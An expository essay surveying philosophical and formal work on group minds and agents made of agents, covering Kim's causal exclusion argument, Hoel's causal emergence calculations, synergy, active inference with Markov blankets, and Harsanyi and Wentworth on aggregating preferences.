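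Conlin and colleagues mention a dieter who used an object to do part of a calculation. He needed three quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese, so he measured out half a cup, cut it into quarters and removed one. He didn't have to multiply the fractions.

A group agent has members who are agents themselves, so neither case involves one. The notebook and the cottage cheese have no goals, so even if they are parts of a mind, they aren't thinkers inside it. Otto and his notebook form a single-level agent with a larger boundary than usual. The ship's team has both kinds of part, since it uses its chart somewhat as Otto uses his notebook, and its sailors have minds of their own.

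One can accept either idea without the other. Someone who thinks notebooks are only tools may still think that courts have views. Clark and Chalmers also allow that another person could play the notebook's role. If a man relies on his wife to remember his appointments, her memory might be part of his mind, but the two of them wouldn't form a third thinker.

### Nations and consciousness

The best-known thought experiments about group minds concern consciousness, but the functionalist argument for group cognition doesn't claim that groups are conscious. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block imagined that a billion people in China each do the job of one neuron. They communicate by radio, following simple rules about when to signal, and together control an artificial body as a brain would. Functionalism seems to imply that this system has the same mental states as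 a person. Block found this hard to believe, especially for experiences such as pain.

The system would pass the minimal test for cognition by design, since its body does whatever a person's would do. But it would be a poor example of multi-level cognition, because the people's own goals play no role in controlling the body. As with the chips in a GPU cluster, any device that followed the rules could replace them.

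Real nations are different because their citizens act on their own beliefs and desires. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that materialists, who think that everything is physical, should take seriously the possibility that a nation is conscious. They already accept that rabbits are conscious. He asks them to imagine aliens whose brains are spread through their limbs, or are made of millions of insects instead of neurons. If such aliens talked and behaved intelligently, a materialist would probably consider them conscious too. The United States has vast numbers of parts that exchange information, and it monitors itself, defends itself and responds to events. Schwitzgebel finds no principled reason for a materialist to include the aliens and exclude the country.

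One possible reason is that consciousness can't be nested. Putnam's 1967 functionalist theory of pain included a rule that a thing that feels pain can't consist of parts that could feel pain themselves. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single sufferer. Block replied by imagining that tiny aliens in spaceships gradually replaced the elementary particles in your body and flew their ships so that your body worked exactly as before. Under Putnam's rule, you would stop feeling pain as soon as your parts were conscious, although your brain and behavior seemed the same.

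Schwitzgebel thinks, for similar reasons, that rules against nesting are arbitrary. But his conclusion depends on materialism, and a reader who finds a conscious United States absurd could take the argument as a reason to reject materialism.

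## Whether the higher level does any work of its own

Even if an ant colony has a goal, one can doubt that the goal makes anything happen. Each ant that carries another to the new nest does so because of what it has sensed. If the ants' behavior accounts for the move, the colony's goal seems to play no part in causing it. This doubt about causes applies to a person and her cells as much as to a colony and its ants. It differs from Rupert's objection, which is that group minds add nothing to explanations.

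### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the doubt its standard form in several works, including *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). He was writing about minds and brains. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains, most philosophers have given up immaterial minds, so they now ask how mental properties, such as wanting a drink, can matter to what a body does. Applied to the colony, Kim's argument has four premises:

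1. The colony's goal depends on its ants and their surroundings, so it can't change unless something about them changes.
2. The goal isn't the same thing as any particular state of the ants, because many different arrangements of ants could have it.
3. The ants and their surroundings are enough to cause the move.
4. An effect doesn't regularly have two separate causes that would each have been enough.

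It follows that the colony's goal doesn't cause the move. The fourth premise allows for coincidences, such as two hunters' bullets hitting a deer at the same moment, but it would be odd if everything a colony did were such a coincidence.

To avoid concluding that wanting a drink has no effects, Kim preferred to give up the second premise where he could, by identifying a mental state with whatever physical state plays its causal role in a given creature. In *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, Beakley says Kim's target was the functionalist claim that mental properties don't reduce to physical ones even though everything is physical. The usual argument for group minds is also functionalist, so it faces the same problem.

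Kim also thought that many properties of wholes have effects of their own. A ten-kilogram table has effects that none of its parts has, and nobody thinks its weight competes with theirs as a cause. Similarly, a colony with a certain number of ants in one place, connected in a certain way, can do things that no single ant can. The doubt is only about whether the colony's goal, understood as something that differently arranged colonies could share, has effects of its own.

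### Competing ideas of a cause

Some critics reply that the argument proves too much. Kidneys depend on cells, cells on molecules and molecules on particles, so by the same reasoning each would lose its effects to the level below. Ned Block pointed out that if there is no lowest level, causal power would drain away and nothing would cause anything. Kim answered that identities prevent this, because if a kidney just is an arrangement of cells, the two are a single cause.

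Others question what Kim means by a cause. In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet was enough to make it peck, but crimson would have worked just as well, so "because it was red" is the better answer to why it pecked. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the two don't compete as causes. Yablo thinks mental and physical states are related in much the same way.

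Interventionists such as James Woodward hold, roughly, that X causes Y if an intervention that changes X, without affecting Y by some other route, would change Y. Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) use a similar idea to find the level at which a cause lies. Suppose an ant colony has moved to nest B after a particular sequence of recruitments. If a slightly different sequence would also have led to B, then the exact sequence didn't make the difference, and the colony's pursuit of the better nest is a stronger candidate for the cause. If it would have led to nest A instead, the details did make the difference. On this account, we can only find out which level contains the cause by studying the ants.

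Michael Baumgartner objected that the interventionist test can count against higher-level causes, because it requires holding other possible causes fixed, and nobody can change a colony's goal while holding everything about its ants and their surroundings fixed. Woodward replied that the requirement doesn't apply to variables related in this way. A doctor can't lower a patient's total cholesterol while keeping every type of cholesterol constant, but can still ask what lowering the total would do.

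Kim thought of causing as producing, and considered mere dependence between events too weak to count as causation. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, argues that the premises of the exclusion argument don't fit well with any systematic theory of causation. Beakley likewise thinks the argument fails under many accounts from the philosophy of science. If causes are difference-makers, the fourth premise is no longer convincing, because the ants' exact movements can be enough to bring about the move without being what made the difference. The argument is much harder to reject if causes are producers. People who use "cause" in these two ways could still agree about the result of every experiment on ants.

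### Causal emergence

Some scientists have tried to settle the question by measurement. *Emergence as the conversion of information* describes a reductionist "null hypothesis" that higher-level descriptions are useful only because they compress information the lower level already contains. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues argued in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, 2013) that a higher level can have stronger causal relationships than the lower level that fully determines it, which they called *causal emergence*.

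Their measure, *effective information*, is how much we can learn about a system's next state from its present state when an experimenter sets the present state at random. The intervention separates causes from mere predictors. The Intrinsic Perspective's *A primer on causal emergence* points out that swimwear sales in June could predict air conditioner sales in July, although changing swimwear sales needn't change air conditioner sales.

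*Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) explains the theory with a system that has four states. Three of them lead at random to one another or back to themselves, and the fourth always stays put:

| Present state | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 | Next is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
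| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Uncertainty is measurable in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss and a choice among n equally likely outcomes has log₂ n bits. If the experimenter starts the system in each state equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about it. Someone who knows that the system started in state 1, 2 or 3 still has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty. Someone who knows that it started in state 4 has none. The average is 3/4 × 1.585 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the effective information is

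2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

We can now group states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and call the fourth state B. Each always leads to itself. If the experimenter starts the system in A and B equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the starting state removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, so grouping the states has raised it by 0.19 bits.

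A bad grouping lowers effective information. If one group contains states 1 and 2 and the other contains 3 and 4, it falls to about 0.08 bits. To rule out groupings that score well by discarding too much detail, later work described in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) requires higher-level states to predict lower-level ones to a set accuracy. The good grouping loses no predictive accuracy, because knowing that the system is in A gives the same odds for its next exact state as knowing that it is in state 1.

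Grouping helps in this example because it removes noise. In *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016), the same system with seven random states instead of three has 0.55 bits at the lower level but still 1 bit at the higher one. As the number of random states grows, the lower-level figure approaches zero while the higher-level one stays the same. Hoel compares this to sending a message through a noisy channel, where a good code lets the message get through despite errors. Grouping can also help in a system without noise if many states lead to the same next state, since it then matters little which of those states the system was in.

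*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) examined more than a dozen measures from fields such as philosophy, statistics and genetics, and found that all of them showed causal emergence in some cases, so the result doesn't depend on one formula. *Emergence* (2025) describes a study that applied the idea to data on networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species. The study generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. This finding concerns which description of a cell's proteins is least noisy, and it doesn't show that either kind of organism has goals.

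### The choice of weights

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the gain comes from how the two calculations weight the states. At the lower level, the experimenter starts the system in each of the four states a quarter of the time, so it starts in A three quarters of the time and in B one quarter. In the higher-level calculation, the system starts in A half the time and in B half the time, so the two calculations describe different experiments.

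If the higher level uses weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the uncertainty about its next state is 3/4 × log₂(4/3) + 1/4 × log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits. Knowing the starting state removes all of this uncertainty, so the effective information is 0.81 bits at both levels and the gain disappears. The gain also disappears if the experimenter changes the lower-level weights instead, starting the system in states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each and in state 4 half of the time. Both levels then have exactly 1 bit. Aaronson notes that when the weights are compatible, the exact state always gives at least as much information as the group, because the exact state determines the group.

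Hoel (2025) replies in *Causal Emergence 2.0* by defending equal weights at each level. Otherwise, he argues, an engineer testing a light switch would have to weight its positions by the atoms involved. This is a fair point about experiments, because medical researchers also assign patients to a drug or a placebo without counting the molecular states of each. It is a less convincing reply to Aaronson, who asks whether we learn more from one level than the other when both describe the same experiment.

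In the 2025 theory, Hoel tries to avoid the problem by replacing effective information with two simpler quantities. The *sufficiency* of a cause is the probability of the effect if the cause occurs. Its *necessity* is 1 minus the probability of the effect if the cause doesn't occur. Hoel scores a level by averaging each quantity over all the level's transitions, adding the averages and subtracting 1. In the four-state example, the average sufficiency at the lower level is 1/2 and the average necessity is 5/6, so the score is 1/3. At the higher level, both averages are 1 however A and B are weighted, so the score is 1.

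The gain therefore survives Aaronson's objection, but it partly reflects a change in the prediction being scored. The lower-level score is low because it is uncertain which of states 1, 2 and 3 will come next, and the higher-level score doesn't depend on that distinction. A fairer test uses the same effect at both levels, such as whether the system will be in A at the next step. Starting in state 1 is sufficient for this because it guarantees the result, but its necessity is only 1/3 because two of the other three states also lead to A. Starting in A is fully sufficient and fully necessary.

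This is a quantitative version of Yablo's point about the pigeon. Hoel gives a similar example, in which a thermostat reads 20°C. The temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact positions of the particles in the room weren't, since many other arrangements would have produced it. So the revised theory supports the claim that a higher-level state can be the better answer to what made the difference. It doesn't show that the higher level causes anything that a complete lower-level account would fail to predict.

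Hoel accepts that higher levels can be fully reducible to lower ones, and that causal emergence disappears if each lower-level state leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one. He thinks hardly any causal model in science meets this condition. But Kim's third premise concerns complete physical causes, not the noisy models that scientists use. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, concludes that the original theory supports only epistemic emergence, which concerns our knowledge. Aaronson adds that reductionists never denied that he scratches his nose because it itches. They deny only that such explanations are a problem for physics.

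The original theory picked out a single best level. The revised theory also measures how a system's causal workings are spread over several levels, which is closer to what a theory of multi-level cognition needs. It groups the states in steps and records how much each step raises the score. If pᵢ is step i's share of the total gain, then the *emergent complexity* is

EC = Σ pᵢ × log₂(1/pᵢ).

EC is 0 if one step out of four provides the whole gain, and 2 bits if all four contribute equally. The journal version, *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026), compares two similar eight-state systems. The one with structure at intermediate levels scores 2.56 bits, and the other scores 1.67. The calculation assumes one particular order for grouping the states, and combining the many possible orders is still an open problem. The calculation also doesn't include goals, so a computer chip or a weather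 system could score high.

### Synergy

A whole might also carry information that its parts lack when one studies them separately. Many staircases have a light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom. The light is on if exactly one of the switches is up, a rule that logicians call *exclusive-or*:

| Top switch | Bottom switch | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off |
| Down | Up | On |
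| Up | Down | On |
| Up | Up | Off |

If all four rows are equally likely, someone who sees only one switch learns nothing about whether the light is on, so each switch alone gives 0 bits of information about the light. Someone who sees both switches knows whether it is on, so together they give 1 bit.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, use exclusive-or as an example of *synergy*, which is information that sources provide only in combination. Their method, *partial information decomposition*, divides what two sources reveal about something into four parts:

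total = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundant + synergistic.

Redundant information is what either source would provide alone. Suppose two guards each watch one door of a building, and a visitor is equally likely to come in by the first door, by the second or not at all. Together the guards always know which of the three happened, so they provide log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of information. In an example with the same structure, Williams and Beer find 1/3 of a bit unique to each source, because each can confirm one outcome that the other can't. Another 0.585 bits are redundant, because either source alone narrows three possibilities to at most two. The last 1/3 of a bit is synergistic, because only the two guards' reports together can establish that nobody came.

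It is debatable whether the redundant part is really the same information, since a guard who saw nobody rules out a different door than her colleague does. The total is much less controversial than its division into parts. There are several rival ways to divide it, and *Shared Information* (2012) reported that it was hard to give every part a plausible value even for exclusive-or.

A whole can even have a lasting property that none of its parts reveals. In an example from *Reconciling emergences* (2020), a row of lights changes at random, except that an even number of lit lights usually stays even and an odd number usually stays odd. If there are ten lights and this pattern holds 90% of the time, knowing whether the current number is even or odd gives about 0.53 bits of information about whether the next will be, while knowing the states of any nine lights gives none.

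Synergy is therefore a good reason to study the parts together, but it doesn't answer Kim's exclusion argument, because it compares the whole with the parts taken separately. Kim's third premise concerns all the parts together, including how they are arranged, and the states of all ten lights determine whether the number of lit ones is even.

Synergy isn't evidence of cognition by itself, either. The staircase light has synergy, but it has no other way to stay on if someone cuts a wire. Redundancy can be just as useful to a thinker. If hundreds of bees know about the same hole, a swarm can lose some of them and still find it. Likewise, synergy in a group of language models doesn't by itself show that the group has a goal. To show that, one would have to disturb the group and see whether it recovers.

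### Levels that run on their own

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, look for levels that we can predict without following the level below. They start with a computer that runs the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on a and b but not on which electrons carry them, so we can predict c without knowing any physics. Rosas and colleagues call a level *causally closed* if interventions on it are enough to guarantee specific outcomes at the same level, and they treat such levels as software.

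One way to find closed levels is to build two predictors of a higher-level process. The first uses only that level's history, and treats two histories as the same if they lead to the same forecast. The second uses the full history of the lower level but still forecasts only the higher level, and it usually draws more distinctions. If the extra distinctions don't improve the forecast, the higher level is closed, meaning it can be predicted from its own history alone.

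In the four-state example, the group A is part of a closed level. Someone who knows that the system is in A gains nothing by learning that it is in state 2, because it will be in A next time anyway. The bad grouping isn't closed. State 3 leads to the group of states 1 and 2 two thirds of the time, but state 4, which shares a group with state 3, never does, so it helps to know which of the two the system is in. (A Markov blanket also makes some variables irrelevant to others, but it separates a system from its surroundings instead of one level from another.)

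The equations for the honeybee swarm describe a closed level, since they predict the shares of committed scouts without tracking individual bees. Real groups may be closed only some of the time. If one ant has seen all the nests and can make the colony's choice by herself, counting the ants at each nest is no longer enough to predict that choice, and knowing what she will do helps. Checking whether information about individuals improves a prediction made from group counts is therefore a way to test for a higher level without deciding whether that level has a mind.

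Rosas and colleagues also suggest why living things might have closed levels. Heating a glass of water is easy, but changing the speed of one chosen molecule in it is almost impossible. An organism has to control itself and its surroundings using a reasonable amount of energy, so it benefits from levels at which crude actions have reliable effects.

Hoel objects that closure shows only that a higher-level description is valid, not that the higher level contributes anything. If each of the four states in the example never changed, A would still belong to a closed level, but the exact states would be just as reliable. Closure is also not specific to cognition. A gas in a sealed tank has no goals, but its temperature and pressure are largely predictable from each other without knowing about particular molecules.

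### Whether minds are discovered or ascribed

In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Hoel calls causal emergence a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real". Others think an agent description can be useful but not real, or that "real" could only mean "useful" here.

Dennett defends a position between these in *Real Patterns* (1991). Suppose an image has 10,000 dots in alternating blocks of black and white, with 100 stray dots of the wrong color. Describing it dot by dot takes 10,000 bits. Stating the rule for the blocks and listing the strays takes far fewer, since each stray's position takes about 13.3 bits and all 100 take about 1,330. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. If a random half of the dots were the wrong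 color, the rule for the blocks would no longer shorten the description, so the pattern would no longer exist.

Daniel Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns in behavior, much as a glider is a pattern in the Game of Life. A glider moves one square diagonally every four steps, so after 100 steps it will be 25 squares away diagonally, unless it hits something. Calculating every square would give the same answer but take far longer. Predicting behavior from beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, also takes much less work but is occasionally wrong.

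This makes goals partly discovered and partly ascribed. Whether a colony's behavior has a short description doesn't depend on us, but it may have several good ones. One observer might say that a colony wants the best nest it can find, and another that it wants any decent nest, the sooner the better. Dennett thinks that if one description is simpler and the other is more accurate, there may be no further fact about which goal the colony really has.

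Levin puts more weight on control. He treats the claim that something has a goal as a prediction that certain tools will work on it. Changing what a clock does requires rewiring or rebuilding it, while a thermostat needs only a new setting. A dog responds to rewards, and a person may respond to reasons. His laboratory predicted that flatworm tissue has something like a setting for its final shape, and this approach worked when a drug made some two-headed worms regrow with one head. Predictions at different levels can hold for the same person, since surgery, a drug and an argument can all change what that person does.

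Realists answer that describing something as having a mind can be useful even if it doesn't have one. John Searle distinguishes features things have in themselves, such as mass, from features that depend on people, such as being a paperweight. Calling a dry lawn thirsty helps us decide when to water it, but nobody thinks the lawn wants water. A person in pain is in pain whether or not it helps anyone to think so. The pain example is strongest for consciousness, which cognition in the minimal sense doesn't require.

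Block (1981) gives an argument that doesn't rely on consciousness. He imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up what to say. An observer could take the intentional stance toward it with complete success, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence, because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance. The example is meant to show that we care how a system produces its behavior as well as how well we can predict it, even if there are far too many possible conversations for such a machine to exist.

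There is also a risk of regress. If having beliefs meant that some observer found it useful to ascribe them, that observer's own beliefs would need another observer, and so on. Dennett can avoid this because his patterns exist even if nobody notices them. Levin's bets do need an observer, but he counts organisms and their parts as observers, since a cell also has to anticipate its neighbors. The regress could therefore end with observers that predict things without having beliefs in the demanding sense. A realist would say that such observers aren't really interpreting anything.

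The minimal sense of cognition avoids much of this dispute, because researchers can test for it by blocking a colony's path and seeing whether it finds another. The lookup machine might pass such a test too, so a realist will want evidence about how the system works inside. She would count the stop signals in a honeybee swarm as better evidence of a mind than the swarm's good choices, though the signals may still not be enough.

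## Formal theories of agents made of agents

A general theory of agents made of agents would describe the ant and the colony, or the worker and the firm, with the same mathematics. Kulveit thinks no good theory of this kind exists yet. He compares the situation to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers each knew a lot about conflict and cooperation but had no common mathematics for it.

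### Kulveit's requirements

Kulveit wants a theory that meets three requirements:

1. The objects at every level are of the same type.
2. That type is "agent", so the objects in some way represent goals and beliefs.
3. The theory is expressive enough to describe real situations.

"Type" has roughly the meaning it has for programmers. Adding two numbers gives another number, which can be added again. But if agents in a theory vote and the outcome is a contract, the outcome is a different type of object from the voters. Suppose the tenants in each of four buildings vote on a rent agreement for their building. The four resulting agreements have no preferences, so they can't take part in a vote among the buildings. Someone would have to add four new agents by hand, perhaps by assuming that each building wants whatever its agreement says. Kulveit calls a theory *scale-free* if one can keep moving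 to higher levels without changing the type of object.

He has in mind real situations such as conflicts between levels and cults that gain agency in ways that harm their members. He also wants to allow different beliefs at different levels, and to define what it would mean for a whole to be kind to its parts.

Existing mathematics covers some of how agents can be made of other agents. Game theory describes agents at the same level. Social choice theory, the study of voting and similar procedures, describes how members affect a group but not how the group affects them. Cartesian Frames, a theory by Scott Garrabrant, represents an agent roughly as a table with a row for each thing the agent could do, a column for each way its environment could be, and the result in each cell. The table contains choices but no goals, so it can't represent a company's wish for more loyal employees.

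In a market, influence runs in both directions, because traders determine prices and prices change what traders do. In the AXRP interview, Kulveit objects that buying and selling is too limited a form of interaction. Real agents also make deals outside the market, and some people sabotage themselves.

### Markov blankets and free energy

Kulveit is more hopeful about active inference, because it is an attempt to express everything as beliefs. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed the theory, which starts with a boundary.

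A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes a system's inside statistically independent of its outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term. In active inference, the blanket has sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Suppose a submarine's crew can learn about the sea only from sonar and gauges, and can affect it only through the propeller and the rudder. The instrument readings are then the sensory states, and the propeller and rudder settings are the active states. Someone who knows all of these would learn nothing more about the sea by reading the captain's mind.

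An agent behind a blanket has to guess what is outside. Let x be the hidden state of the outside, s what the agent senses, q(x) the probability it gives to x, and p(x, s) the probability its model gives to x and s together. Its *free energy* is

F = Σ q(x) × ln[q(x) / p(x, s)], with the sum running over the states x.

For example, a fish looking for shade starts out thinking that the shade is equally likely to be on its left or right. According to its model, its left eye sees darkness 80% of the time if the shade is on the left and 20% if it is on the right. The left eye then sees darkness. Under the model, the joint probability of this observation and shade on the left is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the joint probability of this observation and shade on the right is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

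- If the fish still gives each side 50%, F = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.92.
- If it gives the left 80%, F = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69.

No other belief gives a lower number, and Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, also gives 80%. Reducing free energy is therefore a way to approximate good reasoning. The remaining 0.69 measures how surprising the darkness was, given the fish's model. The fish can't reduce this by changing its belief, but it can change what it senses by swimming somewhere else.

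The theory treats action as a way of making predictions come true. In the AXRP interview, Kulveit gives the example of someone who predicts that he will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. His hand is empty, so he can either give up the prediction or pick up the cup. On this account, a goal is a belief that the system makes true by acting. Without such beliefs, a system would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. Active inference theorists suppose that evolution fixed some of these beliefs, so that a cold animal can't simply learn to expect the cold. Kulveit says neuroscientists largely accept that brains predict their inputs, but that the extension to action is more controversial.

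### Nesting

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* explains how the blankets of several agents can combine. Suppose two robots are carrying a table and talking by radio. Their cameras and wheels face outward, so they belong to the blanket of the pair. The radio link faces inward, so it is part of the pair's inside, along with everything inside each robot. The pair then has the same mathematical form as a single robot, and one can group pairs in the same way. This requires that the robots affect each other only through their blankets. If one could write directly to the other's memory, it would be less clear that there were two agents.

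Combining Markov blankets doesn't show what the larger agent believes. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) cites a derivation by Heins and colleagues for the Ising model, a network of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbors. If one treats each magnet as an active inference agent, the whole network also performs inference, with its own model. The 2026 paper instead starts from the group, constructing the model that a school of fish would need to estimate which way the water gets darker. Its hypothesis is that the school's collective movement carries out this estimate. Earlier work usually gave each fish a small copy of the school's model, which this approach doesn't require.

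### A two-scale simulation

Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, built a simulation in which free energy falls at two scales. Two agents, A and B, live on a ring of 60 cells and don't know which cell they are in. Each has two targets that it wants equally, one shared with its partner and one private. At every step, each agent

1. receives a yes-or-no chemical signal, which is more likely in one part of the ring;
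2. chooses to stay or move one cell, depending on which brings its beliefs closer to its desires;
3. notices where its partner is relative to itself and how its partner last moved;
4. revises its beliefs about both positions so as to reduce free energy.

A's chemical sensor is excellent and B's is nearly useless. Kaufmann and colleagues then varied two abilities. *Theory of mind* lets B use A's behavior as evidence. Suppose A wants to be at cell 15 or 30, and has stopped 12 cells ahead of B. B can infer that its own position is probably cell 3 or 18. *Goal alignment* makes both agents give up their private targets and pursue only the shared one. If the shared target is cell 30, B can infer that it is probably at cell 18.

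To measure performance at the group level, Kaufmann and colleagues imagined many copies of the pair and treated all the agents together as one system. The system's "belief" is how the agents are actually spread around their food, and it "expects" them to be close to it. Its free energy is

F = Σ q(d) × ln[q(d) / p(d)],

where q(d) is the share of agents at position d relative to the food and p(d) is the expected share. A complete run of the agents' simulation counts as a single step of inference by the system. They ran each combination of abilities 180 times.

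| Model | Theory of mind (B only) | Goal alignment | How B did | System's free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Slow and inaccurate | High |
| 2 | Yes | No | Faster than in Model 1 | No clear improvement |
| 3 | No | Yes | Slower than in Model 2 | Clearly lower |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Clearly better | Lowest |

Theory of mind alone helped B but not the system, because each agent was still as likely to go to a private target as to the shared one. Goal alignment alone helped the system but didn't make up for B's poor sensor. Paying more attention to a partner isn't always better. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that an agent that relies too much on its partner risks following one that knows as little as it does.

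They say that the group's intelligence emerges from the bottom up, without outside incentives. But they turned on goal alignment themselves, and agents with no other target unsurprisingly end up near the shared one. The copies of the pair also never interact, so the "system" is more like a set of repeated experiments than a colony.

Low free energy also isn't quite the same as success, because it means only that the system is close to the state it expects. Suppose a system expects 80% of its agents to be near food. Its free energy is 0 if exactly 80% are, and about 0.22 if either half or all of them are.

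Finally, Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no senses and takes no actions. They sketch an extension in which it would act on its surroundings after every run and adjust its members' abilities. That would bring it closer to being an agent in the same sense as A and B.

### Blankets on the map and in the world

Supporters of active inference often treat a Markov blanket as the real boundary of a cell or an animal. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) argues that this confuses what it calls Pearl blankets and Friston blankets. A Pearl blanket is part of a statistical model and shows which variables the model's user can ignore. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a boundary in the world. Finding a Pearl blanket doesn't establish that there is a Friston blanket in the same place.

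A simple model shows the difference between statistical separation and a physical boundary. Rain makes a street wet, and the wet street makes cars skid. Once we know that the street is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help us predict whether cars will skid, so the wetness statistically separates the rain from the skidding. But the wet street isn't the physical boundary of an organism. If we add to the model that rain also makes it hard for drivers to see, the wetness no longer separates the rain from the skidding, although the street hasn't changed.

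Bruineberg and colleagues also distinguish inference *with* a model, which scientists do when they study a system, from inference *within* a model, which the system itself would do. If the movements of the school of fish fit a model of estimating darkness, the school may be doing the estimating, or the model may just be a good way for scientists to predict the school.

*The empire strikes back* (Ramstead, 2021) disputes both distinctions. In support of this reply, one can argue that a biologist's drawing of a cell membrane is also a model, and that we cannot describe boundaries without models. We believe in the membrane because models that include it work so well. But the case for each blanket then depends on evidence about the particular system, which is much of what the critics wanted.

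Friston (2022), in *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, asks whether any one Markov blanket is privileged. A theory of nested agents needs many blankets, but there are too many. If even a wet street can be part of a blanket, having one doesn't make something an agent, so the theory needs further evidence of agency, such as whether the system repairs damage to its boundary.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

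Economists have a different approach, which starts from preferences. In 1955, John Harsanyi considered a group whose members all maximize expected utility. He assumed that the group does so too, that everyone uses the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant that doesn't affect its choices:

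U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

*Why Not Subagents?* has an example with two friends, John and David, who have to agree on a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose these are their utilities:

| Topping | John | David | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
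| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With equal weights, the pair should order pepperoni. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and if David's utilities counted three times as much as John's, pepperoni would score 3 + 3 × 2 = 9 and anchovy 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, so they should order anchovy.

The assumption of shared probabilities matters. Suppose one director wants her firm to grow and expects a merger to make it grow, while another wants it to shrink and expects the merger to shrink it. Both vote for the merger, but at least one of them is wrong about what it will do. Economists call this *spurious unanimity*.

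In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) study groups whose members have beliefs too imprecise to compare every pair of options. They show that a principle of respecting unanimity, extended to cover opinions that members haven't expressed, in most cases makes one member a dictator over the group's tastes. They attribute this result to spurious unanimity, and find less drastic rules by weakening the principle to avoid it. A group of agents with different beliefs therefore can't always become a single utility maximizer just by respecting what its members agree on.

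### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth considered committees that accept a change only if it makes at least one member better off and none worse off. These committees don't add up their members' utilities.

Suppose John and David use this rule. If they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni, both agree. If someone offers anchovy instead, John refuses. If they already have anchovy, David refuses to swap it for anything else in the table. So the pizza they end up with depends on the one they start with.

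The pair's preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that they don't rank anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni. This is different from indifference. If they were indifferent between anchovy and mushroom, and preferred pepperoni to mushroom, they should also prefer pepperoni to anchovy, but David vetoes that exchange too. No single utility function can represent these preferences, because it would assign each topping a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Wentworth thought the result gave some theoretical support to the idea that a human mind consists of subagents, because people's preferences can also depend on where they start.

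A skeptic could say that the vetoes alone explain why John and David get stuck. If they tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, they would still be two agents but wouldn't get stuck. Incomplete preferences are therefore evidence of something like a veto, and subagents are only one possible source of it.

Wentworth later argued with David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, that such a committee will tend to make agreements that complete its preferences. With the utilities above, suppose there is a 50% chance that the friends will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and a 50% chance that they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, nothing changes. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes:

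- John loses 1 in the first case and gains 2 in the second, so on average he gains 0.5.
- David gains 2 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so on average he also gains 0.5.

Both agents should sign. The pair will then act as if it preferred pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom, which is the same ranking that Harsanyi's sum gives with equal weights.

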